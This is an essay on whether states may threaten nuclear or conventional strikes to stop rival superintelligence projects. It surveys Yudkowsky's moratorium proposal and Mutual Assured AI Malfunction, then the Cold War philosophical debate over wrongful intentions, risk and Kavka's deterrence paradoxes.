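# The ethics of threatening nuclear retaliation to stop AI development

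## What has been proposed, and why it raises a moral problem

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence hold that states should be ready to use force to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A few accept some risk of nuclear war to do so. They fear an AI catastrophe, in which AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of control. A nuclear-armed state might therefore consider threatening nuclear retaliation against any country that tried to build superintelligence. But a nuclear attack on another country's people is one of the clearest examples of something a state may not do. The moral problem is whether a state may threaten such an attack if the threat would prevent an AI catastrophe.

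Philosophers and bishops argued over a version of this question during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each stood ready to destroy the other's society in response to an attack. The AI version is stranger because the state would be trying to prevent a research project rather than an attack, and the people running the project may sincerely believe it is safe.

### The moral terms

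Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return for an act, while deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of extinction from AI, uses economic sanctions threatened against an aggressor as an example of punishment and weapons sent to the aggressor's likely victim as an example of denial. In the case of AI, a state practises denial if it threatens to wreck a rival's computers before the training of a dangerous system is finished, and punishment if it threatens to destroy the rival's cities afterwards.

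The timing matters for the ethics. Carrying out a threat of denial achieves the state's aim by stopping the project. But a state carries out a threat of punishment only after deterrence has failed, when killing people can no longer prevent the act it was meant to deter. Governments have usually answered that punishment makes their next threat believable. That defense is weak if the act being punished has already set off human extinction.

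Just-war theory, the body of thought on when and how states may fight, includes two rules that apply here. Discrimination forbids intentional attacks on noncombatants, and proportionality forbids harm that exceeds the good one can expect to achieve. A nuclear attack intended to kill a city's residents breaks the rule of discrimination whatever its results. A missile strike on a data centre might satisfy that rule and still be disproportionate, for instance if it were likely to start a nuclear war.

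These rules reflect a wider disagreement about how to judge acts. Someone who judges acts by their consequences will compare the likely results of making the threat with those of staying silent. A threat that works kills nobody, so making it may well be the better choice if it greatly lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe and adds only a little to the chance of nuclear war. Someone who judges by prohibitions holds that certain acts, such as deliberately killing the innocent, are wrong in themselves, even if they lead to better results overall. On this view, the threat can be wrong even if no missile is ever launched, because under the Wrongful Intentions Principle it is wrong to intend, even conditionally, what one knows it would be wrong to do.

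People who fear catastrophe often also fear that a rival could keep its superintelligence under control and use it to dominate everyone else. That harm is different from extinction and very possibly smaller, so an argument that justifies a terrible threat to prevent extinction may not justify one to prevent domination. The proposals below differ in which of these harms they address, and some don't distinguish between them.

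### Three different threats

People who speak of a nuclear threat over AI may have any of three things in mind.

Nuclear retaliation is a nuclear attack made in response to a prohibited act, whether or not the attack can still stop or undo that act. One form targets a population. For example, Washington could threaten to destroy Shanghai with nuclear missiles if Beijing completed a superintelligence. The residents of Shanghai would not have built the system, and killing them would not switch it off.

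Another is a nuclear disabling strike. A disabling strike is a nuclear or conventional attack meant to stop an AI project before its completion. Suppose a state moved its AI computers into tunnels under a mountain, and a rival threatened to hit the mountain with a nuclear warhead while training was still under way. The warhead would kill people in nearby towns, perhaps a great many, but their deaths would not be a means of stopping the project. The example is rather artificial for now. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that the data centres used for the most advanced AI are so large and give off so much heat that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Conventional weapons can reach them, so there is little military reason to use a nuclear one.

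A conventional disabling strike can also risk nuclear escalation. Suppose an alliance threatened to fire cruise missiles at a data centre in Russia after Moscow had warned that it would answer any such attack with nuclear weapons. The alliance would not be threatening to use nuclear weapons itself, and Russia would do any nuclear killing that followed. But the alliance would have knowingly exposed its own citizens to that risk, along with many people in third countries whom nobody had consulted.

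A person can consistently accept the conventional strike and reject both nuclear ones, or accept a nuclear strike on a remote facility and reject the destruction of a city. The moral puzzle about threats arises only when carrying them out would be wrong. People who think it right to bomb a data centre as a last resort need no special theory to explain why they may threaten to bomb it, but they would need one to explain why they may threaten nuclear retaliation against a population.

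### Yudkowsky's proposal

The best-known call for force came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in a March 2023 article for TIME magazine. He was responding to an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause. He wrote that six months was too short and called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs (the long computations that produce an advanced AI system), with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap over time, and track every specialised AI chip sold.

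The article became notorious for its account of enforcement. It argued that if a country outside the agreement was building such a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. It also called for diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that the allied nuclear powers would run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

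Many readers took this as a call for nuclear war. Vice ran the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Others thought Yudkowsky wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He replied on Twitter that he had proposed neither. He meant that the allies should destroy a dangerous data centre by conventional means, even if its owner was a nuclear power and threatened nuclear retaliation. He was willing to risk a nuclear exchange that the other side would start. He added that the taboo on using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him, and that he could not imagine a reason to use them on a data centre.

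The article's wording supports him, since it mentions an airstrike and accepting a risk but never a nuclear attack by the allies. He is therefore proposing a conventional disabling strike that risks escalation. Its purpose is to prevent an AI catastrophe rather than a rival's dominance, because he thinks nobody could control a superintelligence well enough to dominate anyone with it. He also claims that extinction would be worse than nuclear war, and someone could use that claim to defend much worse threats than his.

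In the same reply Yudkowsky said something about threats in general that bears directly on the moral problem. Laws and treaties rest on force, he observed, and to threaten force and then not have to use it is, in his view, "not very morally distinct" from using it. On that view a threat gets no discount for having worked. A state that would be wrong to carry out a nuclear attack could not excuse the threat of one by pointing to the peace it had kept. He can say this comfortably because he believes the airstrikes would be justified if it came to that. (He allowed that George Orwell, who cared more about the count of actual bodies, also had a point.)

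### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper describes a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states threaten to sabotage one another's bids for AI dominance. They argue that a state that rushes may lose control of its AI and endanger everybody, and that a state that succeeds may overpower its rivals. Either prospect, they think, gives the rivals reason to disrupt the project.

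The scheme includes physical attack. MIRI lists the responses that the paper describes, in order of escalation: covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, kinetic attacks (those using missiles, bombs or other physical force), and broader hostilities that put assets unrelated to AI at risk. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the argument from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), mentions strikes on energy infrastructure as well as on computing, and a power station that supplies a data centre may also supply a hospital.

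None of those steps is described as a nuclear attack. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after being struck first, but Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel a teaching device. They write that mutual assured destruction rests on nuclear retaliation, whereas MAIM rests on pre-emption, and they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article published alongside the paper, is less careful in its wording. It says the United States must make clear that a rival's superintelligence project "will provoke retaliation". The means it discusses are cyberattacks on data centres, so "retaliation" here refers to a disabling strike, not a nuclear one.

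Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage can be morally justified. A critical analysis by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They reply that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because seeking total dominance is the coercive act and sabotage can be a proportionate response to it. This is plausible for a cyberattack that spoils a training run. It becomes less plausible as the response escalates, because proportionality depends on how many people the response kills and how sure the attacker is that the bid for power was real. The argument gives no support to attacks on a population.

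MIRI argues that sabotage may do little to stop a rival, because developers monitor training closely and can restart from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI's author had seen, sabotage slowed AI projects on both sides but never halted one, though he concedes that the sample is small. If sabotage can only delay a project, a state facing a determined rival would need a heavier threat. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to fall back on attacks outside the AI project, which amount to punishment.

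So a policy that begins with disabling strikes could, if the strikes failed, drift towards the kind of threat that is hardest to justify. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, and that it is useful even when it only slows a rival or steers it to safer methods. But they also say that if a rival ignores every warning, other states could justifiably consider "sober next steps", without saying what those are. MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, when advanced chips are being made or gathered in data centres and a state could still hope to stop the work without punishing anybody.

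### Who defends an explicit nuclear threat?

Hardly anyone has proposed threatening nuclear retaliation to stop AI development. The clearest case is a short essay that appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, in the summer of 2025. It sets misalignment aside and considers only the danger of domination by a rival. In its scenario, China is close to superintelligence and the US Congress is deciding on an ultimatum that threatens a pre-emptive nuclear strike if China refuses to stop. The essay predicts that China would do the same if the United States were ahead. It argues for an early global moratorium to avoid this situation, but says the threat of "eventual nuclear repercussions" would probably still be needed to make states comply. Starting early would at least leave years to check a suspected violation before anyone acted on it.

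The essay does not specify whether the repercussions would fall on a data centre or a city, or discuss whether carrying them out would be right. Readers gave it a net score of minus four and left no comments. It is weak evidence that others share its position, and it would be unfair to attribute that position to people who support MAIM or Yudkowsky's moratorium. The stronger reason to examine the nuclear threat is that two ideas in the better-known proposals lead towards it: that extinction would be worse than nuclear war, and that sabotage alone may not be enough.

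### The builder's own nuclear threat

The state that is building the AI may have nuclear weapons too, and may threaten to use them if anyone attacks its project. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official. The report defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. That is a lower bar than superintelligence, and the main worry is that China will reach it first. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, Stokes wants American agencies to work through scenarios for disrupting a Chinese project and to assess what intelligence would justify each measure. He ranks missiles and bombs as the final option, the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate.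 TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented this as a recommendation to bomb, much as Vice had done with Yudkowsky.

China's state-run daily Global Times replied with an editorial, *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, which observed that both countries are nuclear powers and that what a strike would mean "needs no elaboration". This hints at nuclear war without threatening it, and a newspaper does not commit a government, but it shows how readily the prospect of a strike brings nuclear war to mind. A cyberattack could also carry this risk. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and another nuclear power could take the same view of an attack on its computing infrastructure.

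Fear could push in the same direction. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that states will take large risks to keep their ability to threaten a nuclear strike if AGI endangers deterrence, say by helping one side find or disable the other's missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war once it had lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

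Yudkowsky argues that the allies should tell a hostile nuclear power early and explicitly what they will do. If they truly believe that a Russian computing cluster could kill everyone, he reasons, they will bomb it whatever Russia threatens, and the worst outcome is for Russia to build it because it expects them to back down. This reasoning has some merit, but the approach works only if Russia gives way, and Russia may have made an equally explicit threat of its own. Yudkowsky cites Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent for striking a dangerous facility in another country, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

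### Where governments stand

As of December 2026, no government appears to have made or endorsed a threat of nuclear attack to stop AI development. The American government publicly favours continued development. Asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, President Trump replied, "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a hostile opinion piece. States have attacked data centres, but as targets in ordinary wars. Mint's *Decoded* describes Iranian drone strikes on Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and Ukrainian strikes on three data centres of the Russian company Yandex in October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers*, Iran's security chief has since threatened AI data centres again, as economic targets if the United States resumes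 its war with Iran.

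## Is it wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do?

Many critics of nuclear deterrence objected to the intention behind it, even when it worked. A government that sincerely threatens to destroy a city has decided to commit mass murder in certain circumstances, and they thought that decision was wrong even if the circumstances never arose.

### What a conditional intention is

A conditional intention is an intention to do something if a certain condition is met. Suppose a president has decided to destroy Shanghai if China completes a superintelligence. Her decision is conditional, but it affects what she does now. As the philosopher Gerald Dworkin notes in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), people with such intentions take steps to be able to act and to learn whether the condition has been met. The president would keep missiles aimed at the city and have her intelligence agencies watch China's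 largest data centres.

The president can intend to destroy Shanghai without wanting to. People normally intend an act because they want to do it or want its results, but the philosopher Gregory Kavka pointed out in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that deterrence is different. The president wants to have the intention because having it may stop China, and she can want that while dreading the act.

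An intention is different from a prediction, a threat or a risk. A leader who has decided nothing may still predict, knowing how he behaves under pressure, that he would probably fire. A threat is something a leader says or does to influence somebody else, and he can make one after secretly deciding never to carry it out. A government can raise the risk of nuclear war even if nobody in it intends a nuclear attack.

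### Why the intention might be wrong

Under the Wrongful Intentions Principle, it is wrong for the president to intend to destroy Shanghai if she knows that destroying it would be wrong. An official who sincerely believes that destroying Shanghai would be right is mistaken about the act but does not violate the principle. Kavka doubted that the principle holds for deterrence, but he thought it otherwise so obvious that philosophers rarely argued for it. Although Aquinas, Kant and Bentham agreed on little else, he found the principle at least implicit in the work of all three.

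He reported several grounds for thinking it wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. Most people think that a man who sets out to commit a murder, and fails only because his victim has a fatal heart attack first, is just as bad as a murderer. They also think that someone who plans a wrong and then has a change of heart has corrected a moral failing, which suggests that the intention was already a failing. And people often treat an intention as the first stage of the act, so that it shares the act's moral character.

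Kavka saw that these grounds seem to cover conditional intentions too. Suppose a man resolves to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again, and the neighbour never does. The man is as bad, or nearly as bad, as if he had been insulted and had killed him. He deserves no credit for the neighbour's restraint, just as the other man deserves none for the heart attack.

A condition can make a moral difference, however. The British philosopher Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), gives the example of intending to imprison someone if a court duly convicts him, which is acceptable, whereas intending to imprison him whatever happens is not. But the condition helps only because it makes the imprisonment itself right. If an act would still be wrong once the condition was met, Kenny argues, the condition does not excuse the intention. Nothing that happens in a Chinese laboratory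 changes the moral status of the children of Shanghai, so on his view the president's intention to retaliate is not excused by being conditional.

Kenny also quotes the philosopher Barrie Paskins, who bases the principle on how people deliberate. Accepting that an act is forbidden means ruling it out as something one may plan or choose. Someone who agrees that she may not destroy a city, but then asks whether she may plan to, has not really ruled it out. I would find this the most persuasive ground for the principle if intentions mattered only as steps towards acts.

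A deterrent intention is also meant to influence other people, who may behave better because they know of it. The would-be murderer's plan had only one likely effect, a murder. Kavka thought deterrence might be an exception because condemning that plan does not settle how to judge someone whose intention will probably prevent a murder.

Kenny recounts a 1983 exchange about this in *The Times*. Clifford Longley had reported an argument that he attributed to a priest, Gerard Hughes. Suppose I have a duty to prevent the occasion for an immoral act, and I can be sure of preventing it only by intending the act. Is the intention still immoral? Bishop B. C. Butler replied that nobody can intend to respond to a situation he is certain will never arise. Deterrence is never certain to succeed, so the people who practise it really do intend the killing. Kenny calls the reply decisive. Kavka answered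 in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987) that the case for the threat needs only a high enough chance of success, and that Kenny gives no reason why anything short of certainty should make the intention evil. Kavka seems right, because Butler shows that the intention is real without showing that it is wrong.

Philosophers disagree about the principle that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. *Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* (1989), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, defends the principle without exceptions. It argues that any theory meant to guide action must include it, and that rejecting it would commit a country to seeking a corrupt leader, since a good one could not form the intention to retaliate. Anton Markoc's dissertation at Central European University concludes that intentions are irrelevant to whether an act is permissible.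 He concedes that the strongest evidence for this is negative, in that attempts to show that intentions are relevant have failed.

### The Deontologist's Argument

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology* (1985), gave the name "Deontologist's Argument" to the best-known use of the principle. (A deontologist is someone who judges acts by duties and prohibitions.) The argument has three premises:

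1. The nuclear attacks that a state must threaten in order to deter would be wrong.
2. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what it would be wrong to do.
3. A state cannot practise nuclear deterrence without conditionally intending those attacks.

It follows that nuclear deterrence is wrong, even if it succeeds and no missile ever flies.

Some uses of nuclear weapons may be permissible even if the opening premise is true. McMahan allows that a limited strike on a remote military base might satisfy the rules of discrimination and proportionality. Kenny accepts a few uses as legitimate in themselves, such as nuclear depth charges against submarines or a demonstration shot over an uninhabited area. But both think a state cannot maintain deterrence by threatening only these uses. McMahan adds that a threat of "limited" use frightens an enemy largely because the war might not stay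 limited.

The next premise concerns intentions rather than threats because, McMahan argues, a rule against threatening what it would be wrong to do would also forbid bluffing. He thinks it would be absurd to reject a policy that prevented nuclear war merely because it involved a lie. He also rejects the idea that the intention is wrong because it corrupts the people who have it. That would make President Reagan and Mrs Thatcher the victims of nuclear deterrence, when the people to worry about are those the missiles would kill. For the argument to succeed on its own, the intention must be wrong in itself.

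McMahan thinks the third premise is true of every actual policy, mainly because the officers who would launch the missiles must be ready to obey.

Kenny is the argument's best-known defender, though his version differs from McMahan's. He concedes that a head of government may not have decided to retaliate and that keeping the option open may be enough to deter. But he replies that if it is wrong to intend a massacre, it is equally wrong to be willing to commit one. He is most troubled that deterrence requires everyone in the chain of command to be willing. He regards soldiering as an honourable profession and thinks it horrible that a good serviceman should have to be ready to commit murder on a gigantic scale. He asks defenders of deterrence what they would do if it failed, and he thinks anyone who would go ahead and fire is "a man with murder in his heart".

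The Catholic philosopher Germain Grisez takes an even harder line in *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent* (1982). He compares the deterring state to a terrorist who carries a bomb and will set it off if he does not get his way. The terrorist hopes that nobody will die, but Grisez considers him morally a murderer already, because he is willing to kill if his demands are not met. Unlike the terrorist, the state may be trying to prevent a terrible injustice rather than extort something, but Grisez would not accept that as an excuse. He expected the Soviet Union to reduce the Western nations to puppets if they gave up their deterrent, and he thought they should give it up anyway. He later defended a similar conclusion with John Finnis and Joseph Boyle in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* names Michael Dummett, alongside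 Kenny, as another critic of this kind.

### McMahan's dilemma

McMahan opposed nuclear deterrence, but he thought this was a bad argument against it. He asked whether the ban on the intention is absolute, meaning that no consequences could justify breaking it.

Suppose it is not wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. The intention is still bad, but a good enough result could outweigh it, and defenders of deterrence will say that peace and freedom are such a result. Kenny had put their case with some sarcasm, saying that beside the good of keeping the peace, the intention looks like "a slight and almost metaphysical evil". A critic can reply that deterrence doesn't keep the peace, but that objection is about consequences and no longer depends on the intention. Someone who threatened nuclear retaliation to prevent human extinction would have an even larger good to weigh against the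 intention.

If the ban on nuclear attack and the ban on intending one are both absolute, McMahan argues, then a government that deters successfully does something just as wrong as a government that fights a nuclear war. He reasons that the worse it is to break a duty, the fewer conditions would release someone from it. People think murder is worse than lying, for example, and they accept fewer excuses for it. An absolute duty allows no excuses, so it would be equally wrong to break either ban, which McMahan finds absurd.

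McMahan considers the reply that two acts can be equally wrong without being equally evil. An absolutist might say that it is as wrong to murder one person as to murder a hundred, and still hold that the hundred murders are worse. He grants that a nuclear war would have worse consequences than deterrence and would show greater depravity. But the Deontologist's Argument is about what kind of act each one is in itself, and it still implies that they are equivalent in that respect.

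McMahan also suspects that the argument's supporters don't believe its conclusion. If deterrence were as wrong as nuclear war, they would have to demand that it end at once. Yet the US Catholic bishops condemned the intention to kill the innocent in 1983 while accepting deterrence under strict conditions, and Paskins called for deep cuts in the Western arsenal rather than its immediate abolition. Paskins compared the West to a man whose mistress is suicidally dependent on their affair. The affair is wrong, but it would also be wrong to end it abruptly. McMahan doubts that either the bishops or Paskins would tolerate the actual burning of cities in the same way.

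This is a fair complaint against the bishops and Paskins, but it does not apply to Grisez, who had already attacked the same halfway position. He argued that nobody can tolerate his own wrongdoing while he looks for a convenient moment to stop.

Dworkin's reply to the dilemma is more damaging. He rejects both nuclear war and the intention to wage it, but denies that this commits him to calling them equally wrong, since two acts can both be bad enough to be forbidden while one is much worse. He says that firing a revolver at a baby is less bad if five of the six chambers are loaded than if all six are, but nobody may do either. McMahan's argument depends on the idea that two acts must be equally wrong if nothing can excuse either, and the revolver example gives good reason to doubt this. An absolutist can therefore escape the absurd conclusion, but still has to explain why nothing can justify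 an intention that will probably save millions of lives.

### Sinceria, Incertia and the lone leader

McMahan's other objection is that the argument is mistaken about what would make deterrence wrong. He imagines two small countries that face the same hostile nuclear power. Having a nuclear deterrent makes each country much less likely to be attacked. The leaders of one, Sinceria, fully intend to retaliate. The leaders of the other, Incertia, have heard the Deontologist's Argument and deliberately avoided deciding whether to retaliate. They believe retaliation would be wrong, but they know they might do it under the pressure of an attack.

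Incertia cannot completely hide its hesitation, so its enemy is more likely to attack. McMahan gives no figures, so the ones here are hypothetical. If Sinceria has a 1 per cent chance of being attacked and would retaliate nine times out of ten, the chance that it will use nuclear weapons is 0.9 per cent. If Incertia has a 10 per cent chance of being attacked and would retaliate four times out of ten, its chance is 4 per cent. Incertia is then more than four times as likely to commit the massacre, yet the Deontologist's Argument applies only to Sinceria.

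Kenny has a partial answer, because Incertia's leaders have kept the option open and he condemns that willingness too. But he would then have to judge the two countries equally bad, or Sinceria worse because it is more resolved, even though Incertia is more dangerous.

In McMahan's second case, a head of state has sole control of his country's nuclear weapons and finds using them so abhorrent that he is certain he never would. If he gives up the deterrent, an enemy will very probably attack, and if he keeps it, the chance of attack is negligible. So he bluffs, and he keeps the bluff secret even from his own officers, who sincerely intend to fire if he gives the order. His policy carries no risk that the weapons will be used and probably saves millions of people. McMahan thinks the leader has a duty to follow it. Yet the policy depends on officers who have the forbidden intention, so the Deontologist's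 Argument implies that it is wrong.

A defender might say that only the officers do wrong, since the leader intends no killing. McMahan answers that this would also excuse the citizens of a democracy who demand a deterrent and leave the intending to their government. Dworkin is willing to approve of the leader, and argues that the officers intend only to obey orders, as soldiers everywhere do. This is hard to accept, because an officer who knows that the order would be to destroy a city is prepared to destroy a city. Kenny more accurately describes such officers as willing to massacre if ordered to. Grisez would give the leader personal credit for his secret decision but would still call the public policy murderous.

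### The risk principle

McMahan thinks the real source of people's unease about deterrence is the danger that a government will one day carry out its threat. He therefore replaces the premise about intentions with the premise that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do. He adds that it is wrong to support a policy that carries a risk of wrongdoing, especially wrongdoing in one's own name.

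Kavka had already distinguished deliberately risking killing from risking deliberately killing. Someone who drives a sick friend to hospital at a dangerous speed does the first, because he might cause a fatal accident. A mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang does the second, because gang life may turn him into someone who chooses to kill. McMahan means the second kind of risk, in which a person risks doing something he is free not to do. He says a person with an explosive temper takes this risk when he buys a gun, and a state normally takes it when it builds a nuclear arsenal.

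This principle gives more sensible verdicts on his cases. Incertia's policy is worse than Sinceria's because it is more likely to end in a massacre, and the lone leader is permitted to bluff because he runs no such risk. Oddly, his citizens are not permitted to support him, since they cannot know that he is bluffing. The principle is not absolute. The wrong depends on the size of the risk, and much worse consequences from the alternative could override the principle. It is still deontological in that it concerns the wrongs one might commit. A state's duty to prevent other people's wrongs would be separate.

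Douglas Lackey, in *Immoral Risks* (1985), also criticised deterrence for the risks it imposes. He calculated that the five nuclear powers then practising it contained about a third of the world's population. A nuclear war would also harm people in other countries, who could not impose a comparable risk in return. He also compared deterrence with driving, which people accept although it kills. If a nuclear winter killed 200 million people outside the United States, American drivers, at 20,000 deaths a year, would take 10,000 years to kill as many. Lackey doubted that anyone could honestly expect deterrence to last that long without a catastrophe.

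Risk cannot be all that matters, however, as Dworkin shows with two imaginary defences. Each catches half of an enemy's incoming missiles. One redirects them to the enemy's cities, and the other returns them to their launch sites, which are often near cities. The danger to civilians might be the same, but Dworkin accepts only the second defence. Its operators would not need to change anything if the enemy moved its launchers into the wilderness. The first defence works only by endangering civilians, so its operators would have to aim at wherever the civilians went if they left the cities. Dworkin admits that his view has the awkward consequence of permitting a defence that deflected the missiles onto Switzerland, since the Swiss are no less responsible for the attack than the enemy's own civilians.

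### The three threats compared

Threatening nuclear retaliation against a population fails both principles. Destroying Shanghai because China had completed a superintelligence would be wrong, so a president who sincerely threatened it would have a wrongful intention. She would also risk carrying it out. That risk depends on how likely China is to go ahead and how likely she then is to fire. A government that believes its project is safe, or doubts that anyone would destroy a city over a computer system, might well go ahead. The threat also fails Dworkin's test, because if the residents left Shanghai, she would have to choose another target.

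Defenders of this threat can make an argument that Cold War governments could not easily make. Dworkin allows that threatening people with harm can sometimes be right if the threat gives those same people their best chance of avoiding something worse. He doubted that American deterrence benefited Soviet citizens in this way. But an AI catastrophe would kill the residents of Shanghai along with everyone else, so a threat that prevented one would benefit them. Shanghai's residents would have much less to gain if the only danger were that China would dominate other countries.

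Dworkin's other objections to such reasoning still apply. He considers it paternalistic and acceptable only among members of one community, who can limit the power used on their behalf. He also thinks making people the targets of intentional harm is a special wrong. He notes that people accept accidental deaths from cars but would not accept an institution that killed the same number on purpose, whatever its benefits.

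A nuclear disabling strike is harder to judge, because the Wrongful Intentions Principle rules out the threat only if the strike itself would be wrong. A warhead used on an isolated facility, with few people nearby and little danger of escalation, might resemble the uses that Kenny accepts. A state might intend to strike only if training were nearly finished, nothing else could stop it and the expected deaths were proportionate. That intention may be innocent even if an intention to strike whenever a rival builds a large data centre is not. The threat would still have to deter with those limits attached. Even if the intention is innocent, a frightened government might fire too early or at the wrong place.

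The Wrongful Intentions Principle gives no reason to object to threatening a conventional strike if the strike itself would be right. But Yudkowsky's proposal accepts some risk of a nuclear exchange, in which both sides fire. An alliance that bombed a Russian data centre, suffered a nuclear reply and then destroyed Russian cities would have actually committed the wrongful act. McMahan's principle counts against running that risk, even if nobody in the alliance plans to fire.

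If Russia responded to the airstrike with a nuclear attack, Russia would be the wrongdoer, so a critic has to rely on proportionality to count those deaths against the airstrike. Defenders of limited nuclear war told Kenny that the victim of aggression is not responsible for how the aggressor responds to resistance. He agreed that the aggressor bears most of the blame but held that a government that foresees the response and attacks anyway bears some of it. Unless building a superintelligence is itself a kind of aggression, the alliance would have a weaker excuse than the victims Kenny discussed, because it would have dropped the first bomb.

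The risk principle also bears on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, whose supporters leave open what states should do if a rival ignores every warning. A nuclear-armed government that adopted the policy without deciding how far it would go might have no wrongful intention, but it would be in much the same position as the leaders of Incertia. The less it had decided, the more what it did in a crisis would depend on fear and pressure. A rival that noticed its hesitation would also have more reason to keep developing AI.

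## Kavka's paradoxes and how far the AI case fits them

Kavka believed that a person sometimes ought to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. If he was right, a president might rightly intend, as a deterrent, to destroy Shanghai if China built superintelligence, even though destroying the city would be an atrocity. But his argument covers only a narrow kind of case, and a government relying on it would have to show that its own case qualified.

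### The Special Deterrent Situation

Kavka begins with an imaginary superpower, nation N. Its leaders believe that threatening nuclear retaliation is their only reliable way to prevent a nuclear attack, or nuclear blackmail that would let their rival dominate the world. They are confident that the threat will work if they mean it, but they fear that spies or leaks would expose a bluff. They also recognise that if a surprise attack destroyed their country, it would be wrong to retaliate. Retaliation would punish the guilty leaders and keep them from ruling the postwar world, but it would also kill many millions of innocent people, and the fallout might cause human extinction.

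He calls this a Special Deterrent Situation. A leader is in one if she reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, she probably has to form a conditional intention to harm innocent people.
2. The intention would very likely deter the offence.
3. The offence and the threatened punishment would both do very great harm, and the punishment would do about as much as the offence or less.
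4. If the offence happened anyway, she would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the punishment.

The word "correctly" makes this demanding, because a leader who has excellent evidence but turns out to be mistaken was never in a Special Deterrent Situation. Kavka expected few real examples, mainly because a leader can usually bluff instead.

In his 1987 book, Kavka revised the comparison of harms to include probabilities. The harms no longer have to be similar in size, but the likely good effects of having the intention must substantially outweigh the likely bad ones. A threat that greatly raised the danger of war and only slightly lowered the danger of the offence would fail this test.

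### The assumption about enormous harm

Kavka's conclusion that the leader ought to form the intention depends on a moral assumption. He assumes that when a very great deal is at stake, such as the lives of very many people, one should choose the act with the best expected results, weighting each possible result by its probability. He thinks that in such cases expected results override other moral considerations.

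He then restricts the assumption in three ways. The stakes must be harms to avoid rather than benefits to gain, since few people would accept a serious injustice to one person just to make others better off. People must also be likely to suffer serious injustices if the agent does not do the most useful act. Finally, that act must carry at most a small risk that the agent will go on to do something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent.

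Kavka added the limit on risk to accommodate absolutists, who think that deliberately killing the innocent is wrong whatever the consequences. Forming an intention kills nobody, so an absolutist could accept the assumption if the intention was unlikely to end in killing. He admitted that some absolutists would also forbid the intention or the risk, and Grisez is one of them.

The 1987 book also covers cases in which nobody can calculate reliable probabilities. In those cases, Kavka considers a great deal to be at stake if the possible outcomes of different choices differ enormously. This makes the argument easier to apply to superintelligence, where reliable probabilities are hard to get.

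### The three paradoxes

Suppose the president is in a Special Deterrent Situation. By definition, it would be wrong for her to destroy Shanghai. But intending to destroy it will very likely prevent a terrible offence, so she runs only a small risk of having to carry out the threat, and probably nothing else will prevent the offence. Under Kavka's assumption, she ought to form the intention. So it can be right to form an intention to do something one knows would be wrong, which contradicts the Wrongful Intentions Principle.

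The next paradox is that a rational and morally good president cannot form this intention. She knows there are conclusive moral reasons against destroying the city. If she is disposed to fire anyway, either those reasons do not settle the matter for her, and she is not good, or they do, and she is not rational. She could pledge to fire, but that would only be trying to form the intention. To intend something rationally, a person must be disposed to do it because of her reasons for doing it, and the president has reasons only for having the intention. The good president is, in Kavka's phrase, "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". A vengeful president could form the intention easily, because she would want to punish China regardless of the harm to others.

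It follows that a good president may have a duty to corrupt herself. She cannot just decide to have worse values, so she would have to start a process, perhaps re-education, that she hoped would make her prefer retribution to protecting innocent people. Kavka compares her to a lazy student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. A president who was already corrupt enough to destroy Shanghai might have a duty not to reform.

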